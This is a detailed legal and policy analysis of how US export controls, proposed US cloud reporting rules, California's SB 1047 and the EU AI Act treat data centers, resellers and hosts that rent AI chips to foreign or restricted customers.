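BIS has not set a standard form for these checks, and "sufficient information" could mean anything from a signed statement to a full customer list. Data centers have good commercial reasons to resist giving a chip seller their customer list, particularly if the seller also supplies their competitors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they need. Katten suggests that new contracts ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit a customer,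 suspend its service or end the contract.

The seller keeps most of this information on file and has no general duty to send it to BIS. BIS can therefore investigate a suspicious sale, but the checks alone will not give it an up-to-date list of who rents chips abroad.

### Written notice and monthly reports

A seller that ships without a license must notify the recipient in writing. Besides warning about a later change of use, the seller must state that whoever makes the change has to obtain the license. According to National Law Review, the seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. After receiving such a notice, the operator of the Spanish data center could not plausibly claim that it thought its obligations had ended at delivery.

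Reports to the government arise mainly under a separate part of the rule, which now requires a license for anyone shipping covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries too high. BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement when deciding applications. It can add more countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

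For the five countries, exporters need no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Instead, they must send BIS a report of each month's shipments by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the date.

BIS will therefore learn where American companies are building up compute in Southeast Asia. It is less clear whether BIS will learn who rents that compute. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls a company that rents a data center's capacity a "remote end user", so "additional end users" could include renters. But cloud companies often order chips before they have found customers for them, and in those cases the exporter cannot name the renters.

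### The customer's customer

The control covers both direct and indirect access. In the hypothetical chain from the first section, GPU cloud N rents chips to reseller R, whose customer is a foreign AI laboratory. If the laboratory is Chinese and gets access to 1,000 H100s through R, N is indirectly providing about 15.8 million TPP to a restricted company. If a chip seller knows this, it needs a license to send N more chips for the site.

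N may find it hard to discover the laboratory's involvement. The note's question about ownership would not reveal it, because the laboratory is R's client, not its owner. N would have to ask R about its clients, and R may be unwilling or unable to answer. Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the signs that a data center may need a license. Operators who want to keep buying chips might stop dealing with resellers that will not identify their clients.

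BIS goes further in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, where it says compute can be "for" a restricted company even if that company never accesses the machines. For example, a Japanese AI developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and train a model on them for a Chinese carmaker. The data center's customer is permitted, but the compute is for the carmaker. The same applies if the developer only helps train the carmaker's model, or if it provides the carmaker with a model.

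The wording about providing models could apply very broadly. A developer that trains a model for a single Chinese client knows this and can tell the data center. But a developer with thousands of business customers might provide its model to a few Chinese ones without the data center having reason to suspect it. BIS has not made clear whether "providing" a model includes letting a company use it over the internet. It is also unclear how much computing counts toward the threshold. If the whole cluster counts, one small Chinese client could bring a developer's entire foreign operation under the rule. If only the computing used for that client counts, the developer would have to measure it, and the data center would have to ask for the result.

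Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data center operators may have to amend their agreements with customers, and that those customers may have to amend their own terms of service. The rule can affect these companies even if none of them is Chinese or American.

### The exception for recommender systems

Compute used only for a "commercial recommender system" needs no license if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS online. Such systems suggest products on a shopping site or posts on a social network, and BIS considers them less of a security threat. The report must identify the customer, state how much aggregate TPP it gets and describe the checks the supplier made.

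The definition requires a system "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. Anything that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s abroad to choose which shoes to show its customers, but it would lose the exception if it also used them for a customer-service chatbot.

This will be difficult to check because a customer who rents H100s to recommend shoes can switch them to other tasks. A provider that rents out basic machines will often have little to rely on except the customer's word, possibly supported by a right to audit.

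BIS has also not made clear how long the exception lasts. According to Katten, the preamble separately allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days, after which they need a license. That makes little sense if these systems are exempt, and Katten advises operators to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The February 2027 deadline

Data centers that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before the rule appeared must obtain a license within 90 days if they want to continue. The deadline is February 17, 2027. Applying in time is not enough, so an operator also depends on how quickly BIS works. (A separate allowance gives 30 days for shipments that were already on their way.)

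BIS does not define "significant volume" here, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. WilmerHale also finds that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. Section 744.24 normally controls new shipments and changes of use, but when a data center has served the same Chinese customer since 2024, there has been neither.

Under the rule, those without a license will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS may mainly intend to stop them from buying more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware with each new generation.

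### The older 50% test

BIS also explains in the rule how it interprets section 744.23, the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS now says chips are "for" a restricted company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center. "Primary" means using more than 50% of total compute.

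This test has no minimum size. The following invented cases, each with one restricted company renting H100s, show how the two controls differ:

| H100s in the data center | H100s the restricted company uses | Share of compute | Aggregate TPP | License needed under 744.24? | License needed under 744.23, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4,749,600 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 900 | 45% | 14,248,800 | Yes | No |
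| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 18,998,400 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11,082,400 | No | No |

The 50% test will rarely matter in the future for a business as large as Megaspeed, since a customer such as Alibaba could use a small fraction of its chips and still pass 12,000,000 TPP. The 50% test matters mainly for small data centers and for past conduct, because BIS claims that this test has applied since 2023, while the TPP threshold is new.

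Nvidia had apparently begun using a similar figure before the rule came out. Citing five unnamed people, the Financial Times reported on November 3, 2026, that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*, 2026). Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction orally, for new contracts worldwide. No written version is public, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

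Nvidia's 51% test resembles BIS's 50% test, which suggests that Nvidia either knew the BIS test was coming or had read "for an entity" the same way. But *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 51% as a share of revenue, while BIS counts compute. If Chinese customers get a discount for large orders, they could use 55% of the chips and bring in 45% of the revenue. Nvidia's figure also covers all Chinese customers together, whereas BIS's example concerns a single company that uses more than half of the compute.

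A data center can meet Nvidia's 51% requirement and still need a license under the new control. This could happen at any site with more than about 1,550 H100s, at least if one Chinese customer takes the whole remaining 49%. At a site with 2,000 H100s, that share is 980 chips, or about 15.5 million TPP. Nvidia's message seems to have changed soon after the rule came out. On November 17, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

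### Remote users of chips sold to China

A different duty applies to chips that the United States allows companies to sell directly to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The Federal Register text requires the buyer's know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users, such as parties prohibited under part 744 of the EAR, which includes the Entity List.

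The Chinese buyer therefore screens its own remote users, with no TPP threshold and no percentage. (The policy does contain a 50% figure, but this one limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive.)

The difference from the November rule is odd. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. A Chinese cloud company with a license for H200s could apparently rent 1,000 of them to another Chinese company that is not on a blacklist, after checking that company's identity, but a data center in Malaysia would need a license to provide the same company with 1,000 H200s. BIS might answer that it has already reviewed the sale to the cloud company and can attach conditions to it. The comparison is mostly theoretical, since Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

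### Can BIS regulate a service?

The dispute over BIS's authority is about whether the rule controls chips or the service of renting them out. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to extend BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act to a service that non-US companies provide abroad, which BIS's 2009 opinion had placed outside the EAR.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act makes its position harder to defend. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the bill as expanding BIS's authority to fill what many see as a gap. A company that challenged the rule would surely ask why BIS wanted a power it now claims to have. BIS's support suggests that it lacks the power but doesn't prove it, since an agency can support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has.

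The government presents the rule as a way to make its existing restrictions work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) argues that companies should not be able to get around hardware controls by using data centers in third countries. The rule's preamble calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The wording of section 744.24 partly supports this, because each license requirement attaches to the shipment or transfer of an item. Export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with the goods, and the EAR already define an in-country transfer to include a change in end use.

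This argument is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve a restricted company. It is weaker when a foreign operator that already has the chips signs a new customer, because the operator is then only providing a service. A court might accept the part of the rule that covers shipments and reject the part that covers new customers. Even so, an operator that expects to need Nvidia's next chips may not want to challenge the rule in court.

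The press release contains an unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS now has to enforce and explain a text it did not write, which may be why some questions about the rule remain unresolved.

### Was it always illegal?

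BIS's reading of section 744.23, the older control, has angered lawyers more than the new control has. BIS states that section 744.23 "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments whose recipient or end user is a restricted company. On this reading, companies that sent chips to a data center used mainly by one Chinese customer broke the law if they knew about that customer, even if they sent the chips two years before BIS published the 50% figure, and BIS advises these companies to report themselves.

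BIS's reading has some merit. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a company that builds a data center to meet one client's needs is, in an ordinary sense, buying the chips for that client. Neither the 2009 nor the 2014 opinion ruled this reading out.

But a company could not have worked out a threshold of 50% of compute from the words "for an entity". The reading is also hard to reconcile with BIS's own warning of May 2025, which was limited to models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If any shipment to a data center with a Chinese majority user already needed a license, BIS would probably have mentioned it there. The National Law Review ridicules the idea that the ban had been in place all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

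Reporting a past shipment can reduce a company's penalty, but it comes close to accepting BIS's interpretation of the rules and invites an investigation. Staying silent is risky because BIS could later find the shipment in Nvidia's records. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule in response, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up compute the main points for the industry to raise. After comments close, BIS will have only 29 days to settle what "significant volume" means before the deadline for existing services.

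## What has the United States asked its own cloud providers to report?

The remote-access rule does not cover chips in American data centers, which foreign companies can also rent. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have given it more information about this hardware. The first would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The second would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained such models or had enough hardware to do so. Neither rule appears to have been finalized, and proposed rules are not legally binding.

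### From hackers to AI developers

The first proposal began as a measure against hackers, who were renting American servers for their attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department's advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), drew 21 comments.

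President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the effort to AI. It added checks on the customers of foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers that trained large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined both orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and took comments until April 29, 2024.

The proposal defines IaaS broadly, including free trials, whole machines, shares of machines, and "managed" services in which the provider does some of the configuration. It also covers proxy services and content delivery networks, which matter much more to hackers than to AI developers. A managed platform on which customers run their own training programs would probably have qualified, but a ready-made chatbot would not have.

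A "US provider" is any US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. BIS left out foreign subsidiaries after commenters objected that covering them would exceed the 2021 order. A Singaporean subsidiary of an American cloud company would therefore have had no obligations when renting out its own chips, though it might have counted as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity.

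### Checking the customer

Each provider would have had to write and follow a "customer identification program". It would first have had to find out whether each customer and all the customer's beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If they were all US persons, the other requirements would not have applied. The provider could not have relied on the customer's word alone, and would have had to make reasonable efforts to establish who the customer was.

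For a foreign customer, the provider had to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the locations from which it would use the service;
- its means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses it used to reach the service, with the date and time of each access.

The provider had to check the customer's identity, using documents or some other method, before opening the account. It had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. BIS decided against collecting national identification numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome.

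Most of this information would have stayed with the provider until an investigator asked for it. BIS would have received an annual certification that covered the provider's procedures at length but included very little about its customers. It would have described how the provider checked customers and detected large training runs, and listed the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts the provider had not managed to verify, and its foreign resellers.

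The list of resellers might have been the most useful part. When the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost of the proposal, it did not know how many foreign resellers American providers had, because the providers treat that number as confidential. It assumed that about half of providers had at least one.

### Answering for a reseller

An American reseller would have counted as a provider and owed all the same duties directly to the government, though it could have adopted the customer identification program of the company whose capacity it sold. A foreign reseller would have owed its duties to its American supplier, which would have had to make them a condition of doing business.

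The supplier had to make sure the reseller had a written program that met almost the same standards as its own. The supplier also had to certify the reseller's program to BIS every year and give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that the reseller was not following the program, or was making no good-faith effort to keep hackers out, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

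So the supplier was responsible for the reseller's checks but did not have to repeat them or collect the names of the reseller's customers. This let a reseller keep its client list from a supplier that might try to poach the clients. But the supplier would have found it hard to detect a reseller that had an excellent written program and did not follow it.

It is unclear how the rule would have applied to two resellers in a row. The explanation preceding the rule describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. A second reseller has its account with the first, so under this description it is only a customer. The first reseller would have had to identify it, but it is not clear that anyone would have had to make the second reseller identify its own customers. The definition in the rule itself does not specify whom the account must be with, so it could be read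 more broadly.

### Reporting a foreign training run

The proposal required routine reports about named customers only for the training of large AI models that might help hackers, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities or choosing targets. It required providers to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. This covered foreign customers from every country, including close allies.

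BIS planned to publish separate technical conditions defining which models were large enough to require a report, and to update them as the technology changed. One possible test was the amount of compute used for training, for which Executive Order 14110 had set a stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations. Until BIS published its conditions, providers couldn't have known how many reports they would have to file.

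The report had to identify the foreign customer and its ultimate owner, and give much the same contact and payment details that the customer checks required. It also had to describe the training run, including the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates, along with how the customer would protect the finished model and any break-ins over the previous four years that had exposed model weights or code. A provider that rents out bare machines knows little of this and would have had to ask the customer.

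The duty to report depended on "knowledge", which had the same broad meaning as in the export rules, so a provider could not avoid it by choosing not to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited suggestions for warning signs that would create a presumption of foreign training, but proposed none.

BIS gave four examples of transactions a provider would have to report. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a large model. In the third, an American company contracts to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and the transaction becomes reportable when the American company realizes during training that the model will meet the technical conditions.

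In the fourth example, company A agrees to train a large model for a foreign client on machines in company C's data center. Only A has to report the training run. This makes sense, since A knows about the client and C, as the landlord, may only know how much electricity A uses.

### A foreign laboratory buys through a reseller

Suppose that, in the chain from the first section, GPU cloud N is American, reseller R is Singaporean, and R's customer, the AI laboratory, is Brazilian. If BIS had adopted the proposal with a threshold of 10^26 operations, their dealings would have gone roughly as follows.

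Before opening an account for R, N identifies R and its owners, as it would for any foreign customer. N also needs to make sure R has its own customer identification program, and it notifies BIS of that program.

The laboratory then asks R for enough capacity to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. R collects the laboratory's details, identifies anyone who holds 25% of it, and verifies this information before opening the account. N takes no part in these checks and may not know that the laboratory exists.

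R and the laboratory sign their contract on March 1. R knows the planned size of the run, so it has until March 16 to send N a report. N must forward the report to BIS by March 31. BIS can then ask N further questions. N has 15 days to answer and will presumably have to get most of the answers from R.

BIS and N now both know the laboratory's name. The laboratory can still proceed with training, because the proposal required a report and not a license. BIS also proposed a separate power to restrict or ban accounts, but only for people or countries with a record of using American cloud services for hacking or supplying them to hackers.

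If N learns that R has not sent a report, N must tell R about the suspected violation and ask for evidence that R has complied or corrected the problem. If R doesn't provide that evidence, N must stop supplying R until R gives adequate assurances.

The deadlines do not quite match, because R's 15 days can start when R learns of the training run, while N's 30 days start with the transaction. If the laboratory hid the size of the run and R discovered it in May, R could still report on time, but N's deadline would have passed in March.

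If R had been American, it would itself have been a US provider and would have reported the laboratory directly to BIS, so N might never have learned the laboratory's name.

### Which duties a provider could avoid

A provider could ask the Commerce Secretary to exempt it from the customer identification requirements if it had a good program for preventing abuse of its service. The program had to define warning signs of hacking, look for and respond to them, and oversee resellers effectively. BIS would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and had joined an industry group that shares threat information. The Secretary could exempt a provider for a particular foreign reseller on similar grounds, and could revoke any exemption.

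Any provider exempt from the standard identity checks still had to file training reports, which named each foreign customer that it knew was training a large model, and that customer's ultimate owner. In practice, an exempt provider would have needed to keep checking its biggest customers.

The exemption suits the proposal's original purpose, because a provider that watches for attacks may catch more hackers than one that keeps copies of customers' passports. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the proposal's aim but expected its methods to be ineffective. Watching for attacks helps much less with AI training, because a foreign laboratory that trains a model on rented machines looks like any other paying customer.

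### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

The second proposal dealt with American companies. BIS published it in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, and took comments for a month. Under it, a US person had to notify BIS each quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

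A cluster exactly at the size threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so they would take longer.

The cluster threshold is roughly 50,500 H100s if counted in 8-bit operations. It is about 101,000 if counted in 16-bit operations, which many developers use for training and which the H100 performs at half the speed. BIS did not specify which to use. Even the lower figure is about 67 times the 758 H100s that matter under the remote-access rule. OpenAI's Abilene site would easily have exceeded both figures.

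BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It had sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the companies it had identified as likely developers, and the proposal would have required companies to report regularly.

After each quarterly notification, BIS would send the company questions, which it had 30 days to answer. BIS had to ask about the company's training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do something dangerous. A company that had reported once had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

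These questions are mostly for developers. Executive Order 14110 had called for reporting the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but neither is on the list of mandatory topics in the Federal Register text. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added both. It could also have asked cluster owners who their customers were, but the proposal did not require it to.

### Owner, operator or tenant?

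The proposal does not define "possession", which matters a lot when one company owns the chips, another runs them and a third rents them all. Lawyers' summaries use different terms for the companies that would have to report. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* refers to "developers and owners", while Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* refers to AI developers and "hardware providers". A company that runs someone else's chips is a hardware provider in the ordinary sense, but not an owner.

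At Abilene, Oracle would have had to report, since it reportedly bought the chips. Crusoe, which helped develop the site and is its landlord, probably would not have, because a building with power and cooling is not yet a computing cluster.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. A company that has a whole cluster to itself for years arguably possesses it, much as a tenant possesses a house. But OpenAI cannot remove or sell the machines, and it reaches them through Oracle's service. BIS wrote that it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop powerful models, a description that could fit Oracle or OpenAI.

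The most natural reading is that the owner reports, an operator with physical control of the machines probably does too, and a tenant does not. The uncertainty would have mattered little to BIS in this case, because OpenAI would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations as a developer. It would have mattered more for a tenant that used a large cluster for inference or for many smaller training runs. If such a tenant did not "possess" the cluster, BIS would have received a report on the hardware from the owner but none from the company using it.

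### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The revocation removed part of the legal basis for both proposals but did not itself withdraw either one.

| Proposed duty | Basis given by BIS | Position after the revocation |
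|---|---|---|
| US providers identify foreign customers | Executive Order 13984 | Basis intact |
| Government restricts accounts linked to hacking | Executive Order 13984 | Basis intact |
| Foreign resellers identify their customers | Executive Order 14110 | Main basis gone, though Executive Order 13984 mentions "sub-lessees" |
| Providers report foreign training runs | Executive Order 14110 | Basis gone |
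| Developers and cluster owners report quarterly | Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110 | Instruction gone, underlying power remains |

The customer checks, the older half of the January proposal, could therefore survive. Trump himself issued Executive Order 13984 in 2021, and it still requires the Commerce Department to propose them. The rules must also cover how providers verify a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and BIS could argue that a reseller's customer is a sub-lessee. BIS would find it much harder to justify the training reports under the 2021 order, which is about identifying customers and stopping hackers.

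Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the September proposal as resting mainly on Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defense, and a 2012 order passed this power to the Commerce Department. BIS used the power for industry surveys long before it turned to AI models. Now that the 2023 order is gone, BIS is no longer directed to collect these reports, but it could probably still choose to, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

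There is little sign that BIS has taken either proposal further. In February 2026, FR Tracker, an unofficial index of federal rules, listed no final rule matching the January proposal (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). This is weak evidence, because the site had not yet retrieved the proposal's text. BIS could in principle still finish the customer checks, but after so long it would probably want to ask for comments again.

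### California's SB 1047

California came closer to putting such a duty into law. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, mainly covered developers, but it also imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and its machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Initially, these were models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. If the customer returned for a similar amount of compute, the operator had to check the information again. It also had to log the customer's access to the cluster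 and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Unlike the federal proposal of January 2024, SB 1047 made no exception for American customers. It was also clearer than the September proposal about who had to act, because it named the operator. The bill required operators to keep records for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request, but not to report customers to the state.

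Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it chose which developers to regulate by the size and cost of their models, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. The veto also blocked the bill's customer checks by cluster operators, though he made no specific argument against them.

### An American customer in an American data center

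A US cloud provider appears to have no general duty today to tell the federal government that an American company is training a model on its machines, however large the model. The government can demand records with a subpoena or warrant, and sanctions law bars the provider from serving certain people. Those rules apply to particular investigations and customers, so they don't give the government a list of who is training which models.

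Even if BIS had adopted the January proposal, it would not have changed this. Once a provider had verified that a customer and its beneficial owners were American, it would have had no further duties regarding that customer, and the training reports would have covered only foreign persons. Under the September proposal, the developer would have reported its own training run and the cloud company its own cluster. BIS could have compared the two reports, much as Heim and colleagues proposed, but it would have had to ask the cloud company which customer was using the cluster.

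An American subsidiary of a foreign company is a harder case. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary that rented chips in Virginia would have counted as a US person under the January proposal. The provider would still have had to look for foreign individuals who held 25% of the subsidiary or exercised substantial control over it, and would probably have found some. It is less certain that a training run by the subsidiary would have been "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The remote-access rule does not help here, so a provider could have to find out more about a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia than about its subsidiary in Delaware.

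## Must AI developers name the companies that host their models?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to routinely name their hosts, meaning the companies whose machines or buildings they use to train or run models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on the developer. A government could find a model's host by requiring the developer to name it, since a developer normally knows which cloud company it pays.

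The EU comes closest to requiring developers to name their hosts. Its regulator can obtain detailed figures on a developer's compute and can probably ask for a host's name if it has a good enough reason.

### Compute in the EU's model documentation

The AI Act regulates "providers" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* defines a provider as one that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The term therefore covers the AI developer but not a compute provider that only rents out chips.

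A cloud company can still be the provider of models it develops itself, as Google is for Gemini, but hosting Anthropic's Claude does not make Google the provider of Claude. A cloud company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to keep technical documentation for each model. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

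A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form has these entries on compute:

| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed, plus the days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Training compute | Number of operations, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
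| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Compute used for inference | Operations needed for a benchmark task | The same |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model ("downstream providers" in the Act) receive none of these figures.

The form has no entry for the host's name, the data center's location, or whether the developer owns the machines. The AI Office can still use it to estimate how many chips a developer used. If training took 90 days and used 200,000 H100-days, the developer had about 2,200 H100s running on average, but the form wouldn't show whether they were in one building or several.

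The inference figure is even less informative about hosting. It covers a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on 64 chips. This helps show how much computation the model needs to run, but not how many chips serve its users.

The entry on energy refers to hosts indirectly. A developer may write "N/A" if it cannot estimate its energy use because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information, but it should then disclose what type of information it lacks. So the drafters knew that hosts may not share facts developers need, but they did not require the developer to name the provider.

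The form can also reveal some hosts incidentally, because developers must list the channels through which they distribute a model, with links where available. If Anthropic lists Amazon's platform as a channel, the AI Office can infer that Amazon hosts a copy of Claude. That entry would not identify a cloud company that supplies the chips for Anthropic's own service.

The Act arguably goes further than the form, because Annex XI also mentions "other relevant details" of the training. A host's identity could be relevant, for instance, when the AI Office wants to verify an energy figure. But a developer that has completed the official form could reasonably say that nobody told it to name the host.

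### Who receives the documentation

Developers send the form to the AI Office only when the office requests it, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs for its task.

Developers should give downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also lets these providers ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the AI Act. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. A bank's chatbot supplier could try to use this to find out where a model runs, but it would have to explain why it needs the location to understand the model or meet its own legal duties.

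Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the documentation. Even if a developer published every completed entry, the public would usually not learn who hosted the training run.

### Do security duties follow the model to the host?

The Act sets broader duties for models with systemic risk. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". The European Commission's *Recital 115* mentions securing servers and model weights, and controlling physical access. This wording does not limit the duty to hardware the developer owns.

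A developer that follows the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores unreleased model weights. It also restricts physical access to data centers and has them inspected regularly for unauthorized people or devices. These measures apply until the developer securely deletes the weights or makes them available for anyone to download. A model that people can use only through a website therefore stays covered, during both training and inference.

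In the hypothetical chain from the first section, developer D pays cloud C, which rents chips from GPU cloud N in landlord L's building. If a copy of D's model is on N's machines, D now needs to know where those machines are and have some assurance about who can enter L's building. D has no contract with N or L, so it has to get both through C.

The legal duty stays with D and does not pass to C, N or L. D is responsible to the AI Office even if L leaves a door unlocked, so it must negotiate contracts that allow it to meet the code's requirements. A large developer that rents a whole data center can probably insist on inspections. A smaller one that rents part of a shared cluster may have to rely on the cloud company's security certificates. Under the code, a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change.

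The registry is the closest thing in these rules to a list of hosts. It lists devices and their locations but may not include company names, although a street address would usually be enough to identify the landlord. The code does not require the developer to send the registry to the AI Office.

The developer must instead submit a Model Report by the time it releases the model. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it has provided an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The full report describes all the security measures the developer has implemented, and the developer may redact it only where national security law requires. A developer that describes its physical security well would probably mention whose data centers it uses, but it could also describe the standards it applies at "all facilities" without naming any.

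A model is exempt from the code's security measures if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The exemption means a developer can run a fairly powerful model without keeping the registry.

A developer might have to name its host after a security breach. Under the code, a developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The initial report covers the chain of events behind the incident. If the thieves got in through N's network, D would have to report what it knows about that, which would be hard to do without naming N.

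### What the Commission has been able to ask since August 2026

The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Its *Article 91* page says the Commission may request a developer's documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The Commission can almost certainly ask where a systemic-risk model is hosted and who runs the machines, since the security duty in Article 55 covers the model's physical infrastructure. The case for asking is weaker for an ordinary general-purpose model, whose developer has no such duty under the Act.

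Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request information from a model's developer or the developer's representative. It can ask the developer to name its cloud company, but it cannot use this article to make the cloud company hand over records about the developer. This holds even if the cloud company is Google, which also develops models, because a request must concern the compliance of the provider that receives it. If the developer doesn't know which other companies the cloud company relies on, the Commission would have to get the developer to ask the cloud company.

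The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a further power to evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when the AI Office is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including its source code. Such an evaluation could establish what a model can do without revealing where it runs.

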